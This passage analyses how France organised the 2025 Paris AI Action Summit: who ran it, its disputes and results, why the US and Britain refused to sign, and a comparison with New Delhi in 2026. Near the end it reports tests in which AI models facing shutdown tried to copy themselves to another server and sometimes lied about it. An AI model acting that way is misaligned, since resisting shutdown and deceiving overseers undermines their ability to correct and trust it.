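Barnier's government took office on 21 September. Its list of members in the Journal officiel de la République française (2024) includes Clara Chappaz, responsible for AI and digital affairs under the minister for higher education and research. According to Global Government Forum, she was the first French minister with AI in her title, and her predecessor had reported to the economy ministry. According to ActuIA's *Clara Chappaz*, she had worked for online fashion companies before taking over the Mission French Tech, the state's support programme for start-ups, in 2021. She therefore knew many of the French companies that would want a place at the summit. When Chappaz joined the government, Bouverot had been preparing the summit for nearly six months.

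In *Périmètre du portefeuille du secrétariat d'État chargé de l'IA et du numérique*, a written question to Chappaz in October, the centrist deputy Philippe Latombe complained that digital affairs now came last in the government's order of precedence. He thought that moving the subject to the higher education ministry had drastically reduced what she could do. He also worried that featuring AI in the new post's title would mean neglect of everything else, and asked what resources she would have.

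He got his answer five months later, on 11 March 2025, when the summit was over and Chappaz had changed ministries. The answer lists a heavy workload, including European rules on digital markets and online services, cybersecurity, cyberbullying and help for people who struggle with technology. It does not mention the summit, but this is weak evidence about her duties in the autumn, since there was no summit left to prepare by March. The list does show why a junior minister would have struggled to organise a summit as well. On 15 October 2024, less than a month into the job, Chappaz presented a cybersecurity bill to the cabinet.

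Neither the Élysée nor the government seems to have published a division of work between Chappaz and Bouverot. Shortly before the opening, Maddyness, a news site about start-ups, described Chappaz as the government's official representative for the summit and Bouverot as its chief coordinator. In practice, Bouverot remained in charge of the programme and the contact groups. Chappaz spoke for French companies and national policy, and told Maddyness that the best way to support the companies was to give them contracts. At the end of January, she also announced a national institute for evaluating AI and its safety.

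Bouverot's and Chappaz's work overlapped abroad. Chappaz later told the Assemblée nationale that she had travelled before the summit and met researchers, entrepreneurs and members of foreign governments, many of whom wanted to join France in its approach to AI. Bouverot had been having similar conversations since July. The overlap could have confused foreign governments about whom to deal with, but it may also have been useful, because some ministers prefer to meet another minister.

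When Bayrou formed his government on 23 December, Chappaz kept her portfolio and rose from secretary of state to minister delegate. The Journal officiel de la République française lists her under the economy minister, so she had a new superior and a new ministry seven weeks before the summit opened.

### How much continuity did the envoy provide?

The advantage of Macron's arrangement was clearest in the week Barnier fell. Deputies voted his government out on 4 December. The next day, the Élysée hosted a conference called "No AI Without Women" as an official pre-summit event, according to White House Correspondents Insider. Bouverot was in Paris for it and recorded a long interview about her plans for February. Chappaz, by contrast, was now a caretaker who could not be sure of keeping her job.

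The date and the five tracks stayed the same throughout. Bouverot's post was only part of the reason, because permanent offices also kept working. The office that runs France 2030 launched its AI challenges under Barnier and presented the results under Bayrou, according to French government announcements. Chappaz also kept her job when the government changed in December, so a summit under her would have had the same leader from September onwards. Having an envoy made the biggest difference in the summer, between the dissolution and Barnier's appointment, when a minister in charge would have been about to leave office.

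The early start and stable team also left latecomers less room to influence the summit. Parliament's science and technology office published a report on generative AI in November. Its summary, on the Sénat website, compares France's AI strategy with those of almost 20 other countries and makes 18 recommendations, five of them for the summit. By 26 November, however, the main choices were nearly complete, and the organisers had already told other EU governments what the three main results were likely to be.

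Despite this continuity, a serious row broke out over culture. In *Culture relegated at the IA summit*, published on 11 December, Szczepanski (2024) reported strong tensions between the Élysée and both the culture ministry and the creative industries. Macron had promised culture a leading role at the summit, but the ministry and the industries did not think he was delivering it. The Élysée replied that the opportunities and risks for culture would be "at the heart" of the event.

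The dispute was mainly about copyright. Writers, musicians and publishers wanted governments and AI companies to commit to respecting it. The organisers had planned a charter but had dropped it by 4 February, according to *Culture at the IA summit* (Szczepanski, 2025). One of the president's advisers considered the subject too "Franco-French", meaning it mattered little outside France. Six days before the opening, the round table on creation had a vague title and its speakers were still unknown.

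Rachida Dati, the culture minister, publicly answered the adviser. Opening the cultural weekend on 8 February, she said that copyright was "not a Franco-French debate" but a concern of creators everywhere, including in Hollywood. According to the Ministère de la Culture's text of the speech, she also promised a round table on the Monday morning with heads of state, technology companies, artists and the media. She announced a national consultation with Chappaz on how AI companies could obtain cultural works fairly. The creative industries got a round table, but the work on copyright moved from the summit to a French consultation, roughly where the adviser thought it belonged.

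Dati had been culture minister since January 2024 and kept her post under all three prime ministers, so political turnover does not explain this dispute. The same people disagreed for months. Her ministry had an official role in the preparations, coordinating the cultural contributions with Roxanne Varza, but the president's staff could still drop the result the ministry cared about most.

Dati said the weekend was her initiative and that Macron had agreed to it, according to L'Œil de la Photographie. Bouverot had described such a weekend in July, but Dati was already minister then and could have suggested it earlier, so both accounts may be right.

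### Invitations and the American election

The organisers had a good idea of their company guests by mid-January, when the minister, Chappaz, rather than Bouverot, announced several of them. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral, along with executives from Mozilla and Signal.

Expectations of how many heads of state would attend were much too high. In December, White House Correspondents Insider wrote that the summit was meant to bring together more than 95, and Maddyness later gave a figure of over 100. Several dozen came, though participants represented more than 100 countries. Most likely, somebody confused the number of countries with the number of leaders.

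Bouverot had prepared for an unpredictable American election. In July she called the Paris meeting an "ecosystem summit" and said that companies, academics and civil society groups were agreeing to come. This was a sensible precaution because the election would not replace these participants, but a joint statement still needed governments. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French think tank Ifri, said after the summit that the Élysée had wanted an alliance of democracies to support the statement. Trump's victory made that much harder. He repealed President Biden's main order on AI on 20 January, his first day back in office.

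A month after the election, Bouverot described a fairly modest ambition. She accepted that countries and companies would keep competing, and said that the United States had clearly started in the lead. The summit would concentrate on things that people would "still want to agree on". The election did not necessarily prompt this view, which she may have held before November, and there is no sign that the organisers redesigned the programme because of the election.

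When Maddyness spoke to Chappaz, it was also still unclear whether Trump or Elon Musk would attend. Vice President JD Vance went instead. Chappaz told deputies in March that the United Kingdom had been very involved in the preparatory work, so its refusal to sign the statement was not the result of being left out.

### Stargate, DeepSeek and the last three weeks

On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed close to the best American ones and had reportedly cost far less to develop. The next day Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Stargate suggested that a country trying to catch up would have to spend enormous sums, but R1 suggested that a smaller competitor could do well without them.

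Bouverot preferred the second lesson when she spoke to the Assemblée nationale on 5 February. She said DeepSeek showed that open-source software gave newcomers a cheaper and more agile way to compete, and that Mistral and the French laboratory Kyutai had also chosen open source. She warned that DeepSeek's model could give slanted answers to political questions. Nocetti, from the foreign ministry, added that DeepSeek was not fully open source because its developers had not published all their data.

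Christelle D'Intorni, a deputy from the right-wing UDR group, asked whether France could hope to attract investment on the scale of Stargate. Bouverot replied, without giving a figure, that France could make some of the investment itself but needed to join forces with the rest of Europe. Later in the hearing she said France needed more computing power, though not an infinite amount, and that there would be announcements about this at the summit.

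The organisers do not seem to have rewritten the programme, and by Bouverot's account they had settled the round-table titles before either piece of news. The message around the programme did change. On the evening of 9 February, Macron announced in a television interview that private companies would invest €109 billion in AI in France over the coming years. According to Semafor (2025), he explicitly presented this as France's answer to Stargate.

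Companies could hardly have planned investments of that size in under three weeks. The United Arab Emirates had also announced its project on 6 February, before the interview, according to the Tunisian business magazine Managers. So Stargate probably did more to shape how Macron presented the total than to bring in the money. The comparison was less far-fetched than the raw figures suggest, since France's total came to about $1,600 per person and Stargate's to about $1,500, although both were promises.

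The announcement still drew attention away from the contact groups' work. The newsletter cafetech wrote in *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre* that the final days had looked mostly like a vast promotion of France orchestrated by the presidency. Bouverot had told deputies about smaller models and public datasets the previous week, but on the morning the summit opened, the news was about data centres.

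## What did the arrangement achieve, and what did its critics say?

Bouverot and the government set three main aims for the summit: concrete results, wider participation, and international recognition for France and Europe in AI. They did best on participation. The summit produced some concrete results, but they were small, and much of the investment France announced was foreign money for data centres. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, and many supporters of the Bletchley summit thought the Paris summit had abandoned the purpose of the Bletchley summit.

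### Concrete results

The foundation and the coalition for sustainable AI, which Bouverot had promised deputies, both existed by the time the summit closed. The foundation, Current AI, had an initial $400 million, about 15 percent of what she wanted for it over five years. Even some critics of the summit liked the project. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp, who run AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, welcomed its stated aim of putting AI at the service of society.

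The coalition's founding document stressed that members' efforts were non-binding. AlgorithmWatch refused to take part in what it considered window dressing, and instead joined a separate group of more than 100 civil society organisations. According to techUK, only ten of the coalition's 91 members were countries, even though membership demanded little.

The work track also produced a Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work. Companies that signed it promised to train their employees, protect workers' privacy and respect the rights of the people who prepare data for AI systems. Partnership on AI praised the pledge, though its own guidelines had informed the text.

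The organisers did less well on a plan, described by Bouverot in July 2024, to review what AI companies had done about their safety promises. Many of the companies that made commitments in Seoul had kept them, according to CSIS, but none presented its safety plans at the main event, where they talked about new products instead. The organisers do not appear to have published their own review. A review should have been one of the easier results to deliver, since it needed no donors or agreement among governments.

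Chappaz gave deputies a more flattering account on 18 March 2025, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025). She listed the foundation, the coalition and the final statement, which she said was meant to set limits on the use of algorithms in sensitive areas. Her description overstates what a short, non-binding text could do. CSIS thought the statement proposed comparatively few concrete actions. At the same session, Céline Calvez said more than 100 countries had signed the statement, but about 60 had.

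### Who came, and what they could change

Participants came from more than 100 countries, but fewer governments took part (more than 80, by Partnership on AI's count). Published counts of signatories to the summit's statement range from 57 to 64, probably because some governments signed late and because sources treat international organisations differently. Even the lowest figure is almost twice the 29 that endorsed the Bletchley declaration. China, Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa all signed. This was a good result for the organisers, who had complained that 119 countries were outside the main AI initiatives.

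Attendance is a weak measure of influence, however. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) collected the views of three people who had attended the summit or followed it closely. Laura Kupe had helped to run an official side event, where Barbados's technology minister, Marsha Caddle, gave the main speech. Kupe thought the side event reflected a real effort by the summit's leaders to include poorer countries. Faisal Lalani, a researcher on AI governance, agreed that these countries had been included, but he wanted future statements to address their specific problems and contain more commitments that those countries had proposed. Nicolás Grossman, who directs an index of responsible AI, concluded that the summit had missed an opportunity to address the inequalities AI was contributing to.

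David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, made a similar complaint in *'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025). He said the summit could have spent more time on fairer trade between large technology companies and smaller countries, and on access to computing power.

In defence, Chappaz said that France had invited the whole world, not just the countries that build well-known models, so that everyone concerned would have a part in the decisions. This answers a complaint about the guest list, but Lalani and Grossman mainly criticised the results, and the organisers said less about those. Without a published response from the organisers to the ideas they collected, it is hard to prove either that the consultation mattered or that it was useless.

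### Investment and national promotion

Chappaz also told deputies that the partnership with the United Arab Emirates accounted for €50 billion of the €109 billion Macron had announced, and that other projects came from the Canadian investor Brookfield and the British company Fluidstack. Together they amounted to three or four gigawatts of data-centre capacity, which she said was roughly what experts thought France would need in the next few years. More investors had come forward since the summit, and the government had 35 sites available.

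Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, presented a €200 billion plan in her speech. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion, and the Commission would add €50 billion.

The summit was an excellent place to present these figures, but it is unclear how much of the money it attracted. Chappaz herself credited France's low-carbon electricity for the data centres, and most of that electricity comes from nuclear power stations built decades earlier. Macron made the same pitch at the Grand Palais, contrasting Donald Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" with a French version, "plug, baby, plug".

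The most common complaint about presidential control was that it had turned an international process into advertising for France. Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, said before the opening that the organisers seemed to want a "French industry fair". Davies described something similar from inside, with expensive corporate side events and a DJ at the end of the first day. *The Paris Summit*, an analysis by the European Policy Centre in Brussels, welcomed the investment but warned that it should not overshadow the summit's "real failures".

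Bouverot told deputies before the summit that promoting France was the goal, and Chappaz told them afterwards that one objective was French influence. The organisers argued that promoting France and the summit's wider purpose supported each other, because France was rallying other countries around its own vision of AI. This argument has some merit, since most of the governments that attended signed the summit statement. But a host that is courting investors has less reason to ask them awkward questions in public. Some European officials told CSIS that, given the lack of tangible results, they might call for an end to the summits and ask governments to concentrate on the United Nations and the Global Partnership on AI.

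### How much weight did business have?

Müller and Spielkamp thought the summit had adopted the outlook of the largest technology companies. They believed too many of the announcements were based on the assumption that Europe needed bigger models, bigger data centres and looser rules, when it could have backed smaller systems for specific purposes. Bouverot also favoured such systems, so they objected more to the investment announcements than to her plans.

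In parliament the criticism came from the left. Arnaud Le Gall, a deputy from La France insoumise, said the €109 billion gave the state only a small role, and that the Emirati fund behind the largest project was also involved in Stargate. He asked whether Chappaz had any guarantee that the two would be kept separate. She offered none, and replied that France should not dwell on who was paying, because it could not develop models without computing power. She added that France was also building public supercomputers for researchers.

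Not every AI company got the summit it wanted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it a "missed opportunity" in a company statement. He wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Amodei was a prominent guest but could not get these issues onto the main agenda, so the hosts seem to have shaped the priorities more than the developers of advanced AI did.

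### Safety as one track among five

Supporters of the Bletchley process had worried for months that a wider agenda would weaken it. Days before the opening, Neuillé warned that France's strategy risked diluting the progress of the earlier summits. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, said that people concerned about safety felt it had been downgraded.

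The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gave the harshest account of the summit in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He wrote that the organisers had cut discussion of risk out of the summit altogether. Participants hastily arranged their own sessions in hotels around Paris to discuss security threats and company safety plans. The International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had worked on, was discussed in a back room. The opening speaker told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

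Ó hÉigeartaigh also found the discussion of present-day harms muted, even though the summit's defenders usually said it had shifted attention from speculative dangers to real ones. Leslie, who works on the ethics of AI, agreed that the final statement did not deal adequately with harms already happening.

Bouverot had answered the safety critics in advance, saying that Bletchley had taken place at "a bit of a science fiction moment", that nobody could solve everything at one summit, and that there was no evidence that an AI system could escape human control. The last point was already debatable, because in December 2024 Apollo Research had published tests in which leading models, faced with being shut down in a fictional scenario, tried to copy themselves to another server and sometimes lied about it. These results were evidence, although the situation was artificial and the attempts failed.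 In an article published three days after the summit, Bouverot (2025) listed loss of control among concerns about AI, alongside jobs and the environment.

Chappaz went further in March and said safety had been at the heart of the summit, even though the word was no longer in its name. Her best example was the new national institute for evaluating AI, which pooled the work of existing French bodies to save money. The institute was a useful step, but it was domestic and did not depend on the summit's programme.

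In *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, welcomed the Paris statement's move away from existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability and work. They still called the summit a missed opportunity because the leading democracies had failed to agree on an approach to regulation. Critics with opposite views of what the summit should have discussed therefore agreed that it had decided too little.

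Having a track gave a subject a working group, but the people who arranged the main stage could still leave it out. This was probably a bigger problem for safety than the five tracks themselves, since Poupard's track did produce serious work, but the organisers later left trust out of their main results and safety panels out of the official programme. Something similar happened to culture. In *Sommet IA*, an article in a French art newspaper, Pillaudin (2025) wrote that art had been present mostly as a backdrop and that there were few concrete announcements for the cultural sector. Chappaz told a deputy that artists had been represented, and pointed to the consultation she and Dati had announced.

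### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The two refusals raise the most serious doubts about the preparations, because the organisers had spent months trying to build agreement. The two governments gave very different reasons for refusing.

Britain said it agreed with much of the statement. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, it objected that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security. The prime minister's office said the decision was not about the US and was based on Britain's own interests. The government had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

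The American delegation gave no specific reason. Vice President JD Vance told the leaders that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. CSIS heard that the administration disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusion, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cited a report in *The Times* that Washington had insisted on no mention of existential risk, environmental impact or the United Nations. If that is correct, the organisers met only the first condition.

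The United States refused to sign mostly because its policy had changed. The Biden administration had backed the Bletchley process, but its successor took office after drafting had begun in Paris. Close American allies also accepted the wording. Computer Weekly lists Japan, Australia and Canada among the signatories. France could have removed references to the environment and the United Nations, but sustainability was one of its three main results, and many of the countries it had invited valued the UN. France may well have preferred to keep those references, even if it meant losing the American signature.

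The tone of the event was not the obstacle either. The Élysée's statement did not suit the new administration, but the meeting it had organised suited them fairly well. Müller and Spielkamp noted that Vance had said he liked the summit's "deregulatory flavor".

The British refusal is harder to explain. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told the BBC that it was difficult to find anything in the statement the government disagreed with. Tasioulas and colleagues thought that Britain was aligning itself with the United States and already preferred lighter regulation than the EU. Lalani suspected that Britain feared losing American cooperation with its AI institutes. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the decision partly because it would help British companies work with American partners.

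All of these are outsiders' guesses, and Canada and Japan also had a lot to lose by annoying Washington. Britain's stated objection did match a real gap in the statement. The EPC found no substantial safety commitments in it, and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, argued that its weakness had led countries not to sign. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which at least fits its complaint about national security. Britain probably refused both because the text gave it little that it wanted and because signing would have hurt its relations with Washington.

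Better preparation might have helped here. Britain had taken part in the preparatory work, so the organisers had months to find out what it wanted on security. On the last day, the prime minister's spokesman would not comment on what he called "live" discussions, according to The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit*. If governments were still bargaining then, the steering committee's five meetings had not settled the matter.

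Covering every topic in one statement also gave each government more to object to. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Davies that when so many countries draft a text together, they tend to end up with the lowest common denominator. Britain signed narrower agreements, which suggests that governments could have endorsed separate texts on security, work and the environment instead. Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly argued for handling security through its own channels, which he thought the United States would find easier to accept. With separate texts, however, France would have given up the broad consensus it wanted to display.

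More than two countries refused to sign. Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that several others from the Bletchley process had also declined. If more than 80 governments attended and about 60 signed, some 20 did not sign. Their reasons are mostly unknown. Chappaz told deputies that Paris was only a first stage and that France hoped to win Britain over.

### What the organisers did next

Bouverot seems to have kept a role as Macron's representative. The Tokyo Forum, an academic conference, lists her in 2026 as the president's special envoy for artificial intelligence and describes the Paris summit as a past event she organised. Conference biographies are often out of date, and the Élysée does not appear to have published a new mandate, so it is unclear what the post now involves.

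Her position at home is better documented. She and Poupard, who both came from a temporary team, are still listed as co-chairs of the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique. This permanent national council replaced the French Digital Council and can only advise. Its other 15 members include the AI researcher François Chollet, the economist Antonin Bergeaud and four members of parliament.

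Chappaz left the government in the reshuffle of 5 October 2025. A decree of 10 December made her ambassador for digital affairs and AI, the foreign ministry post that Henri Verdier had held when he led the governance track. ActuIA lists the Indian summit, the G7 and the G20 among the events on her agenda. Much of the diplomatic work that Bouverot had done from the Élysée now belonged to a regular ministry post. But as in the months before the summit, France had two people who could claim to speak for it abroad on AI.

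### The New Delhi summit

India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The electronics and IT ministry organised it through the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that already had its own staff and budget. Abhishek Singh, who had co-chaired the governance group with Verdier, headed the programme, so India had some direct experience of the French method. India needed a presidential envoy less than France did, because the office in charge of its national AI policy could also run the summit.

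| | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Presidential envoy and temporary secretariat | Electronics and IT ministry |
| Working groups | Five | Seven |
| Length | Two days, within a week of events | Five days, extended to six |
| Countries taking part | More than 100 | More than 100 |
| Business | One-day event at Station F | Exhibition with over 300 exhibitors, and a round table for chief executives |
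| Research | Two-day conference outside Paris | One-day symposium |

India kept the most distinctive French choice, a very large summit on many subjects, with leaders, companies and researchers in the same programme. It also kept thematic working groups and held a public consultation. The group on "democratising AI resources" resembled the French track on public interest AI, and the one on "human capital" overlapped with the track on the future of work. Safety still had a group, now one of seven, but global governance and culture no longer had groups of their own. After Verdier and Singh's inconclusive discussions, India may have seen little point in repeating the governance exercise, though the ministry's reasons are not public.

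The Indian summit had organisational problems that Paris had mostly avoided. Organisers closed the venue to the public on 19 February, when Prime Minister Modi came to open the summit, although people had registered for that day. Bloomberg reported that a security lockdown before his visit left delegates stranded without food or water. A university had to give up its exhibition stand after its representative presented a Chinese robot dog as the university's own work.

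Critics writing for the website Tech Policy Press complained that India, like France, had treated its summit mainly as a trade event, and that company heads had a high-level forum while civil society had no equivalent. A ministry ran the New Delhi summit, so the similar complaint weakens the argument that the Élysée's control turned the Paris summit into national promotion. The comparison is imperfect because Modi was almost as prominent in New Delhi as Macron had been in Paris, but any government that hosts the world's AI companies has a reason to advertise its own industry.

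Some European officials had thought of ending the series of summits, but Switzerland is due to host the next one in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates the one after that.
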